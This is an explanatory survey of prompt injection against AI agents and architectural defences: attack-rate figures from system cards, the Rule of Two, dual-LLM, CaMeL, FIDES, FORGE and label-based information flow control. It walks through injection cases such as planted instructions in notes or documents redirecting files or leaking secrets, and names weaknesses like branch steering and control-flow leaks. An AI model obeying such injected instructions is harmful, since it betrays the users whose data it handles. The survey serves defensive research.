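Newer models follow injected instructions much less often than older ones. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports results from the Claude Opus 5 system card, Anthropic's account of the model's safety tests. Attacks on browser agents succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 22, 2026) rates that model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation it reports.

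Safeguards outside the model further reduce the rate of successful attacks. Anthropic tested browser agents against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. With Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone and 1.4% succeeded with Anthropic's improved safeguards.

Attack success also depends heavily on the setting. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model used a graphical interface, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 57.1% of the time, even with safeguards.

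| Model | Setting | Attempts | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser | 100 per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding | 200 | 0% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |

The tests differ too much to compare the rows directly, and the Opus 4.5 figures count individual attacks. Still, the two graphical interface rows show how much repeated attempts can help an attacker. Without safeguards, a single attempt against Opus 4.6 usually failed, but at least one of 200 attempts usually succeeded.

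The result for Opus 5 in the browser is much better, though zero successes do not prove a rate of zero. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of attacks, a true success rate of up to about 2.3% would still be compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 2.3%

Real attackers don't choose at random, either. Dong and colleagues cite research by Zhan, Fang and others (2025) in which attacks adapted to particular defences bypassed those defences.

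These rates measure how often an attack succeeds. If a filter or model misses 2% of attacks, developers can reduce that rate with better training. But even a filter that never missed an attack could not show whether an agent has an architectural flaw.

A model that resists injection can still comply with malicious requests from the agent's own user. In tests without Anthropic's production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared, even though it resisted injection at least as well as Opus 5. The hotel's chat agent relies on the model to refuse improper refunds, which a guest can request without injecting anything.

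## Keeping untrusted data away from the agent's decisions

Developers can build an agent so that untrusted text cannot determine the agent's actions, even if the text contains an injected instruction that no filter recognises. The simplest approach limits which abilities the agent has at once. More elaborate designs let the agent read untrusted text but hide it from the model that chooses tool calls.

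### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) names three properties that an agent can have:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

Under Meta's rule, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session. If a task needs all three, the agent should not run on its own, and a person or another reliable check must approve what it does. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. It adapted the idea from a 2019 rule by the project behind the Chrome browser, which Willison quotes in *Chromium Docs* (2025). That rule says code should combine at most two of the following: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

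The office assistant has all three of Meta's properties. Its developer could remove A by letting it read email only from trusted senders. Running it without private data would remove B, but then it could not check the invoice. To restrict C, the developer could let it write only to trusted recipients or have the user approve each draft.

An agent may also switch from one pair of properties to another during a session. Meta's example is an agent that browses the internet without access to private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate when it gains access to internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because the agent's prompt then contains both private data and untrusted text.

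In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the rule because it covers changes of state, which his lethal trifecta leaves out. But he objected that Meta had labelled every pair of properties "safe" in its diagram, although an agent with A and C can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter to its user's security. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

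Ayzenberg replied that the document folder counts as a sensitive system, so the agent that reads web pages and can delete the folder has all three properties and needs supervision. The rule therefore depends on developers correctly judging which systems are sensitive. It also permits B and C together, and an agent with that combination leaked the API key to a debugging service without any untrusted content. Meta says the rule is meant only to guard against the worst consequences of prompt injection and tells developers to apply least privilege as well.

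### The dual-LLM pattern

Under the Rule of Two, one untrusted email in the prompt restricts everything the agent may do. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) had earlier proposed confining the email instead. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted text. The harness, which Willison calls the controller, passes values between them without showing the privileged model any untrusted text.

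Suppose the user asks the office assistant to summarise the builder's latest email:

1. The privileged model requests the email and gives the result a name, EMAIL.
2. The harness fetches the email and stores it under that name.
3. The privileged model requests a summary of EMAIL.
4. The harness gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as SUMMARY.
5. The privileged model requests that the user be shown SUMMARY, and the harness displays the stored text.

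The privileged model receives only the two names. If the email contains an instruction to forward the contract, only the quarantined model receives that instruction, and it cannot send anything. Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model must choose from a fixed list, such as "invoice" or "not an invoice", the harness can check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model.

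Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model defeats it. It assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, which is false if the user has pasted in text from an attacker. The quarantined model may also follow the attacker's instructions when it writes the summary, which could then persuade the user to do something harmful.

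### Six design patterns

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six patterns for restricting an agent, including the dual-LLM pattern. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees, so each pattern deliberately prevents the agent from doing some tasks. All six follow the principle that once a model has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

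| Pattern | What untrusted text can no longer influence | Tasks that become impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Anything the model does, if the text comes from a tool | Tasks in which the model has to read a tool's result |
| Plan then execute | Which tools the agent calls, and in what order | Tasks whose next step depends on an earlier result |
| Map-reduce | How the agent treats other documents | Tasks that require free comparison between documents |
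| Dual LLM | The privileged model's choice of tool calls | Tasks in which the planner has to understand the content itself |
| Code then execute | The program's steps and branches | Tasks whose steps appear only in the content |
| Context minimisation | Later model turns, once the harness has removed the text | Replies that depend on the removed wording |

An action selector translates a request into one of several prepared actions, such as sending a customer a link to their last order. The model never receives the action's result, so an instruction hidden in the order data cannot reach it. A developer has to anticipate every action, so the agent loses much of a language model's flexibility.

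In plan-then-execute, the model lists its tool calls before the agent reads anything untrusted. If the user asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss. An injected instruction in a calendar entry cannot add a call or change the recipient written in the plan, but it can change the body of the email.

Restricting an agent to a fixed list of tools may also leave it too much freedom in choosing their arguments. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a desktop assistant that commits to using only the commands for finding and moving files. An injected instruction could still lead it to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. They prefer a map-reduce design, in which a separate model examines each file and may return only a category. An instruction hidden in a file can then cause that file to be put in the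 wrong folder, but it cannot affect any other file.

Code-then-execute replaces the list of tool calls with a program, which can contain loops and conditions. Context minimisation mainly guards against prompt injection in the user's own request. If a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tells it to give a large discount, the harness can turn the request into a database query and delete the original wording before the model writes its reply.

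Keeping untrusted data away from an agent's decisions limits some applications more than others. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email and calendar assistant loses little from a fixed plan, because strangers' messages should rarely determine its sequence of actions. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more, because if it cannot read the query results, it cannot judge whether they answer the question or whether to try another query.

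### How CaMeL processes a request

CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning") is the best-known code-then-execute system. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It fixes a flaw they had found in the dual-LLM pattern. Willison explains the flaw in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

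In their example, a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model writes a program from this request alone, in a restricted form of the programming language Python. Simplified, it might look like this:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
address  = ask_quarantined("Bob's email address", notes)
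title    = ask_quarantined("the document Bob wants", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

The quarantined model reads the notes and extracts the address and the title. The program can require its answer to be of a certain type, such as a valid email address. Under the dual-LLM pattern, the harness would then send the document to whatever address the quarantined model returned, so an attacker who could edit the notes could redirect the document without changing any step of the plan.

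CaMeL's interpreter, the software that runs the program, attaches tags to every value to prevent this. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe two kinds of tag: sources, which record where a value came from, and readers, which record who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities. A value computed from other values depends on their sources too. Suppose that only the user and Bob may read the document:

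| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| notes | The notes file | The user and Bob |
| address | The notes file, through the quarantined model | The user and Bob |
| title | The notes file, through the quarantined model | The user and Bob |
| document | The document store, chosen by a title from the notes | The user and Bob |

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a short function that receives the call, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. The policy for sending email might require that the user trusts the recipient's address and that the recipient has permission to read the attachment. If the notes contain Bob's usual address, the interpreter sends the document. If an attacker has replaced it with an unknown address, the interpreter blocks the call or asks the user to approve it.

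Asking the user about unknown addresses is a weak point. If the user has never written to Bob, Bob's real address prompts the same question as the attacker's would, so the user has to know which one is genuine.

The separation also has a privacy benefit. The privileged model needs to be capable because it writes the program, but the quarantined model has easier work, such as extracting an address, so it could be smaller and run on the user's own computer. The company that provides the privileged model would then receive the request but not the notes.

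### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a bank, a Slack messaging account and a travel service. According to Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, these four suites contain 97 harmless user tasks and 35 attacker goals. Each test case pairs a task with an attacker goal from the same suite, with an injected instruction in a tool result:

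(40 × 14) + (16 × 9) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) = 949

The benchmark reports how many tasks the agent completes and how often the attacker's goal succeeds. The number of attack cases varies considerably between published runs, from 629 in one to 963 in another. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces earlier results for CaMeL with two models:

| Suite | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tasks completed, o4-mini-high | Successful attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Successful attacks, o4-mini-high |
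|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 62.5% | 0 of 144 | 1 of 144 |
| Workspace | 53.8% | 81.4% | 0 of 574 | 0 of 574 |
| Slack | 48.6% | 68.6% | 0 of 105 | 0 of 105 |
| Travel | 1.4% | 74.3% | 0 of 140 | 0 of 140 |

Only one attack succeeded in 1,926 trials. Task completion rates varied much more, and on Travel the two models differed by over 70 percentage points. These rates correspond to whole numbers of attack trials, so they probably measure how often the agent completed its task while under attack.

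Peters-Gill and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 78.4% of AgentDojo tasks with no defence and no attack. That is well above CaMeL's figures for the same model, but the conditions differ, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much CaMeL lowers completion. They measured this effect directly on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which one agent delegates professional tasks to four others. Across five models and 112 tasks, giving every agent CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points.

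These runs used no policies, so they measured only how much planning without reading untrusted data reduces task completion. Policies can reduce it more. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) tested CaMeL on the 21 Slack tasks with Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. Depending on the model, CaMeL completed 13 to 17 tasks with policies off and 4 to 6 with them on.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a similar drop on a suite of 16 tasks, where CaMeL succeeded in 18 of 48 runs with policies enabled. Some tasks require the agent to read an untrusted file and act on its contents. A strict policy makes such tasks impossible unless someone first vouches for the data.

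In a separate run reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. SecureClaw completed 59. CaMeL also uses more computation than an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended GPT-4o agent on the median AgentDojo task.

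AgentDojo's attacks are a limited test. Willison describes an experiment in which Nasr, Carlini and others attacked 12 published defences, adapting each attack to the defence. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but most of the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. CaMeL's zeros on AgentDojo would therefore be weak evidence on their own. Its design is a stronger reason to expect protection, because the privileged model never receives the injected instruction, however an attacker words it.

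AgentDojo's tasks may also be too easy. *AgentDyn* (2026) introduced tasks that require agents to adjust more as they work, and tested five defences on both benchmarks. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, completed about 80% of tasks under attack on AgentDojo but 53.4% on AgentDyn, and the attack success rate rose from 1.9% to 9.0%.

### What the separation leaves unprotected

Even if injected instructions never reach the planner, the agent can still act on false data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a dual-LLM agent mathematically and concludes that an injection cannot add a tool call, but can make the quarantined model give a wrong answer, which the program then uses. In one of the paper's examples, the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply that the plan already included.

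CaMeL's tags can block that reply if its recipient isn't allowed to read the notes. They don't protect against a false value that the policy permits. In the request about Bob's document, an attacker could change the title in the notes to that of another document Bob is allowed to read. The interpreter would then send the wrong document to Bob's correct address.

A program's choice of steps can also reveal data that it never sends. Let s be a secret that is either 0 or 1, and let a be an answer from the quarantined model. Suppose the plan contains this step:

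if a = 1, make call X; otherwise, make call Y

An injected instruction could make the quarantined model answer a = 1 exactly when s = 1. Anyone who can see which call the agent made then learns s, even if neither call contains it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that tags do not detect this leak if they track data but not control flow, the choice of which step runs next. Assistant B's reply dates revealed the user's budget in the same way. One such choice reveals at most one bit, but a plan with ten could distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible secrets.

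Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that users must specify and maintain the policies. Willison doubts that ordinary users can do this well, since he still finds Amazon's permission system confusing after two decades in security. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, adds that data flows may be harmful in combination even if the policies correctly permit each one.

CaMeL also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists this assumption among the gaps a company would have to close before using CaMeL. If an employee pastes a customer's email into the request, the privileged model processes the email as part of its instructions.

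Finally, some tasks cannot be fully planned in advance. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find an email from their boss and do whatever it says. The plan has to come from the email, so a design that prevents emails from supplying plans cannot perform the task. Debugging is a less extreme case. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) notes that each attempted repair changes the next error, so a programmer cannot list every step beforehand. The paper treats secure replanning as an open research problem.

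Such tasks may be rare in benchmarks. Chow and colleagues cite an analysis of WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, in which no task needed untrusted content to supply new steps. An ordinary program could handle 81% of the tasks, and the other 19% also needed a model to interpret text. The analysis assumed complete, trustworthy interfaces to the websites. Benchmark tasks also tend to have fully stated goals, while a real user may well ask an assistant to "deal with" an email.

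### Planning for a screen the planner cannot see

A computer-use agent operates ordinary programs by looking at screenshots and clicking. It normally examines the screen before every action, which conflicts with keeping untrusted content away from the planner. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) avoids this conflict by having the privileged model write a plan with branches for many possible screens.

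When the plan runs, a quarantined model describes the current screen. Another quarantined call checks the description against a condition in the plan, such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and returns yes or no. The interpreter then follows the matching branch. The plans averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, while CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo averaged 52 lines and 5 tool calls. About half of a plan was fallback steps that a given run would not use.

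Foerster and colleagues tested the design on 109 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. An undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent had solved all 109. The protected agent solved 31 (28.4%) on the first attempt and 62 (56.9%) in at least one of five attempts. The paper's claim to retain up to 57% of performance comes from the five-attempt figure.

With the small open model UI-TARS, the protected agent scored 29.0% on the full benchmark, compared with 24.4% for the undefended agent. This apparent improvement also depends on allowing the protected agent three attempts. With one attempt, its score works out at about 22%, which is what a user who can't tell which attempt worked would get.

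The protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended one. An adapted version of Fides, a related design that calls the planner at every step, used 29.6 times as many as the undefended agent.

This work eases the restriction to tools with predictable results, but it loses CaMeL's protection against false data. A policy can distinguish sending an email from deleting one, but it can't distinguish what two clicks will do when each is only a pair of coordinates. Foerster and colleagues therefore ran the agent without policies and identified a remaining risk they call branch steering. A misleading element on a page, such as an advertisement that resembles a cookie notice, can make the quarantined model return false information, which sends the plan down the wrong branch. The attacker cannot add a new action, but a click already in the plan may lead to a malicious site.

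The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a second model for confirmation, but their attacks got past both safeguards. Making the checks cover more attacks also made them reject more harmless pages.

### Repairing a plan without reading the website

Chow and colleagues built Baya, a web agent that writes and tests a program before it visits a site. The program calls documented operations, such as searching for products, instead of clicking. If the program fails, the planner can revise it up to three times. For each revision, the planner receives the old program and an error message from trusted code, such as a notice that a required field is missing, but no text from the website.

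Separation doesn't always reduce the number of completed tasks. Baya completed 77.8% of 581 WebArena tasks, while an ordinary agent with a browser and the same documented operations completed 66.7%, and one with only a browser completed 55.1%. On WASP, a benchmark of injection attacks on web agents, no attack succeeded against Baya, while 16.2% and 25.5% succeeded against the ordinary agents. But separation did make the agent slower. Baya averaged 327 seconds per task, compared with 87 for the ordinary agent with the same operations.

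Baya's advantage depends on operations that Chow and colleagues wrote by hand for each website before any task began. They did this because the sites' own APIs were incomplete. The test forum's API, for example, supported only a third of its tasks. An agent would not have these operations for an unfamiliar site, and generating them automatically could let an injection on the site corrupt operations that the planner later trusts.

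The restricted error messages also rely on that preparation, because if an operation copied a stranger's text into its error message, the text would reach the planner. Baya's security goal covers only the sequence of actions, so a false product description could still make Baya buy the wrong item.

### When one protected agent instructs another

CaMeL protects a single agent, but Peters-Gill and colleagues found that its guarantee can fail when protected agents delegate work to each other. In their test, a main agent got job applicants' details from a database agent and put a summary of them in an instruction to a notification agent. An injection in the database survived in the summary. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its privileged model read the injection and added an email to an outsider.

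Each agent had followed its own plan correctly. The main agent had tagged the summary as untrusted, but the tag was lost when the text became another agent's instruction. As with the leaked API key, the flaw came from how the components were combined, though here the components were agents rather than tools.

The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each message between agents two parts. One contains instructions, which may not depend on any tool result. The other contains data, which keeps its tags and stays hidden from the receiving agent's privileged model. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo that divides each suite's tools among several agents, with 949 attacks per model:

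| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every attack that succeeded against individually protected agents exploited the gap between agents. Closing that gap reduced the task completion rate on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

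These attacks leave little room for a defence to improve the security of the strongest models. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any defence, so the test cannot show a security benefit from CaMeL for that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this result as evidence of general robustness, because stronger adaptive attacks have succeeded against every frontier model in large tests.

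### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL checks its policies at each tool call, so an agent may do a lot of work before its plan fails. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan has no approval step, CaMeL detects this only when the agent tries to disconnect the computer, perhaps after a long investigation.

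The CaMeLoT extension converts the program into a map of its possible paths and checks the rules against every path before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT describes that path to the privileged model, which can add the missing step. CaMeLoT can also check that something will eventually happen, such as closing every open incident ticket, which a policy on a single call cannot express.

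CaMeLoT simplifies loops to keep the map finite, so it may reject some safe plans. Rules that depend on actual values, such as whether Bob may read a particular document, still can't be checked until the program runs.

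## Controlling where labelled data may go

CaMeL's tags are a form of information flow control, which means labelling data and enforcing rules on where data with each label may go. CaMeL uses these labels with a program written in advance, but they can also protect an agent that chooses each step as it works.

### Labels with two dimensions

A single scale from public to secret loses track of untrusted sources. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, therefore give each piece of data a label with two independent parts. Integrity is either T (trusted) or U (untrusted), and confidentiality is either L (public) or H (secret):

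T ⊑ U

L ⊑ H

The symbol ⊑ means that data may flow from the label on the left to the label on the right. Public data may go into a secret file, but secret data may not go into a public one. Untrusted is the higher integrity label because a place that accepts untrusted data can also accept trusted data, while a place that requires trusted data cannot accept untrusted data.

Any two labels have a join, written ⊔, which is the lowest label at least as high as both. A set of ordered labels with this property is called a lattice (strictly, a join-semilattice), and its use in security goes back to a 1976 paper by Dorothy Denning. If the agent derives z from x and y, the label of z is

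ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

The rule applies to each part separately, so z is untrusted if either x or y is untrusted, and secret if either is secret.

Suppose the office assistant has the user's request, a budget file that only the user can edit, and a web page with the current tax rate. The user's policy is that untrusted data must not influence payments and that secrets must not reach the builder.

| Data | Label | May influence a payment | May go to the builder |
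|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | (T, L) | Yes | Yes |
| The budget | (T, H) | Yes | No |
| The web page | (U, L) | No | Yes |
| A total calculated from the budget and the tax rate | (U, H) | No | No |

Neither the budget's label nor the web page's is higher than the other, because they restrict different things. The total has both restrictions.

Two levels of confidentiality are too few when different people may read different documents. A label can instead list the permitted readers, in which case the join keeps only the readers that both lists share. If the user, the builder and the architect may read the quote, and the user, the architect and the accountant may read the budget, a comparison of the two has the label

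{user, builder, architect} ∩ {user, architect, accountant} = {user, architect}

The assistant may send the comparison to the architect, but not to the builder or the accountant.

### Label creep

In ordinary software, an analyst can often trace which inputs affected a particular output. Nobody can yet do this precisely for a language model, so the safe assumption is that everything in the prompt may have affected everything the model produces. If the prompt contains messages m₁ to mₙ, the model's output has the label

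ℓ(m₁) ⊔ ℓ(m₂) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(mₙ)

Adding a message can raise this label but never lower it. Once the office assistant has read the web page, all its later output is labelled untrusted. The harness would then block a payment to the builder even if the page contained only a tax rate and the user had specified the amount and account. Security researchers call this gradual spread of restrictions label creep.

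One way to reduce it is to work out which messages influenced the model's answer and run the model again with only those. The new answer then needs only those messages' labels. Costa and colleagues describe this method, which six of them helped develop in earlier work, but leave it out of this paper's system for simplicity.

Developers can also divide the work among several agents, so that a label in one agent's memory doesn't immediately affect the others. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with thousands of artificial tasks and measured the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. In tasks of 20 calls, four of them sensitive, the share was about 5 percentage points higher for five agents that communicated through a central coordinator than for agents with an ideal set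 of direct connections.

Using more agents reduced the spread of labels, and so did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. But if every agent connects directly to every other, five agents need 10 connections and 20 agents need 190, and someone has to monitor each one. Labels still spread under the ideal layout because some steps actually depend on sensitive results. The simulation ran no language model and counted labelled calls, not failed tasks, so it shows how design affects label creep but not how much useful work a real agent would lose.

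### How FIDES handles a request

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, reduces label creep by keeping restricted data out of the prompt of the planner, the model that chooses tool calls. As in the dual-LLM pattern, the planner can refer to hidden data by name and have a quarantined model process it. Unlike CaMeL's planner, it chooses its next step after each result and can read hidden data, though doing so raises its label.

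Suppose the user asks the office assistant to check the builder's latest email for a meeting request and, if there is one, to add the meeting to the calendar. FIDES would proceed as follows:

1. The harness labels the user's request as trusted and public, and the planner's context starts with that label.
2. The planner requests the email. The tool returns it with a label on each field, so the sender's verified address can be trusted even though the body is untrusted.
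3. The harness compares each field's label with the context's label. It stores the body in a hidden variable, because adding the body would raise the context's label, and gives the planner only the variable's name.
4. The planner has the quarantined model check the variable for a meeting request. The software forces the answer to be yes or no and stores it in a new variable.
5. The planner reads this answer. If it is yes, the planner has the quarantined model extract the date and time into another hidden variable.
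6. The planner requests a calendar entry and passes the name of that variable as an argument.
7. Before running the tool, the harness checks the labels on the decision to call it and on each argument. If they satisfy the tool's policy, the harness inserts the hidden values and makes the call.

The yes-or-no answer in step 5 comes from an untrusted email, so reading it would normally make the planner's context untrusted. To address this, FIDES includes an answer's type in the answer's label. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, a choice from eight options carries at most three, and free text can carry any amount. A policy can allow an untrusted bit to influence a calendar entry but block untrusted text from doing so. The email's author can then cause or prevent the entry, but cannot use that bit to give the planner a new instruction.

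Costa and colleagues give two basic rules for the check in step 7. The first permits a consequential call only if no untrusted data influenced it. The second permits a call that sends data only if every recipient may read that data. Developers can relax the first rule for some arguments, as the calendar entry requires, or apply only the first rule to an outgoing message. If the user then asks the assistant to send the budget to someone outside its list of readers, the harness can treat the exception as intentional because no untrusted data influenced the request. This is a limited form of declassification, which means deliberately lowering a label, with authorisation, so that data may go where the rules would otherwise forbid it.

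### What FIDES achieved and what it guarantees

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the benchmark also used to test CaMeL. With GPT-4o and no label checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, whose planner could still read hidden text and act on it. With label checks, none succeeded against either agent.

The researchers arrived at these counts by inspecting the results themselves. AgentDojo scored three attacks on the fully protected FIDES as successful. The researchers excluded cases where the harness had blocked the call, the policy allowed the action, or the attack had changed some text without changing the agent's actions. An email can therefore still trick the quarantined model into writing an empty summary without being counted as a successful attack.

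The checks alone stopped the attacks, and the hidden variables mainly helped the agent finish more work under those checks. The table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Suite | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
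| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

On average, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent with checks. It did worse on travel, where the policy allows many tools to run in an untrusted context and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES's score on travel rose to 68%, and its average lead grew to 16 points. Many of the remaining failures were intended. Several banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is designed to prevent.

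The tested version of FIDES did not force answers into a fixed type, because few of the benchmark's tasks needed it. It also chose which data to hide based only on whether the data was untrusted, ignoring whether it was secret. The results therefore support hidden variables and label checks, but provide no evidence about the one-bit answers.

For confidentiality, Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy. An agent satisfies it if repeating any sequence of steps the agent actually followed, but with different secrets, would show outsiders the same data. This is weaker than noninterference because it ignores what outsiders can infer from the agent's choice of steps. Assistant B, which promised an answer on Monday if the quote was over budget, could satisfy explicit secrecy if each reply were fixed text, even though its choice of reply leaks information about the quote. Costa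 and colleagues chose the weaker property because noninterference would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret.

The guarantee also depends on correct labels and policies and on trustworthy tools. FIDES would not stop the weather tool from sending credentials, because the tool's own code sends them after the check.

### Asking a person to raise trust

When a call is blocked, the harness can ask the user to approve it instead of ending the task. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends FIDES to reduce the number of these requests. Its agent, Prudentia, gives the planner the labels and policies so that the planner can look for a plan that violates no policy. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse an untrusted item, or relabel it as trusted.

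Their example is an email listing ten to-do items, each of which needs a consequential tool call. The user has to approve all ten calls if the planner reads the email without endorsement, but with endorsement only has to approve the email once.

With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that requests approval before every consequential action. With o4-mini, it needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 across the tasks it completed), but completed slightly fewer tasks overall.

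These figures assume that people approve harmless requests and reject attacks. Endorsement makes a wrong approval more harmful, because a user who overlooks an injected instruction among the ten items allows it to trigger any number of calls. Kolluri and colleagues offer no equivalent for secrets, because whether someone should release private data usually depends on the situation. Instead, the user approves each disclosure separately.

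### FORGE and two policies for secret files

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, which enforces labels without changing how the agent plans. FORGE builds a graph with a node for every message, tool call and tool result. It adds an edge wherever one event may have influenced a later one, so a model's output is linked to every message in its prompt. Before a tool call runs, FORGE follows the edges backwards from the call and checks everything that may have influenced it against written rules. An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. FORGE traces sensitive data in the same way.

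The graph can support very different policies. One that Palumbo and colleagues tested is the Bell-LaPadula model, which David Bell and Leonard LaPadula published in 1973. It gives every file a security level and every person or program a clearance, and has two rules:

- no read up: an agent may read a file only if level(file) ≤ clearance(agent)
- no write down: an agent may send to a recipient only if clearance(agent) ≤ clearance(recipient)

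The other policy blocks toxic flows. It lets the agent read every file, but blocks an email to an outside address if both untrusted input and sensitive data may have influenced the email.

In the test, an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini had to summarise a document about another company. The document contained an injected instruction to send top-secret merger plans to an outsider. In a separate, harmless task, the agent had to email a colleague a summary of an internal report. Palumbo and colleagues ran each configuration five times and compared the policies with a prompt that told the agent not to leak data.

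| Protection | Files the agent could read | What FORGE blocked in the five attack trials | Trials with a leak | Mean runtime per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning prompt only | All | Nothing | 5 of 5 | 5.3 seconds |
| Bell-LaPadula, top-secret clearance | All | 9 emails | 0 of 5 | 7.9 seconds |
| Bell-LaPadula, secret clearance | Up to secret | 9 file listings and 2 emails | 0 of 5 | 7.6 seconds |
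| Toxic flow | All | 6 emails | 0 of 5 | 11.1 seconds |

The agent completed the harmless task in every trial. The longer runtimes came partly from extra model turns after FORGE had blocked a call.

Five trials say very little about how often an attack would succeed. If the trials were independent, zero leaks in five would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 45% at 95% confidence:

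1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 45%

All the trials also used one injected document and one small model, so a stronger model might have obeyed the warning. How the policies work is better evidence for them than the trials are, because FORGE will block a forbidden email however persuasive the document is, as long as the email passes through FORGE and the labels are correct.

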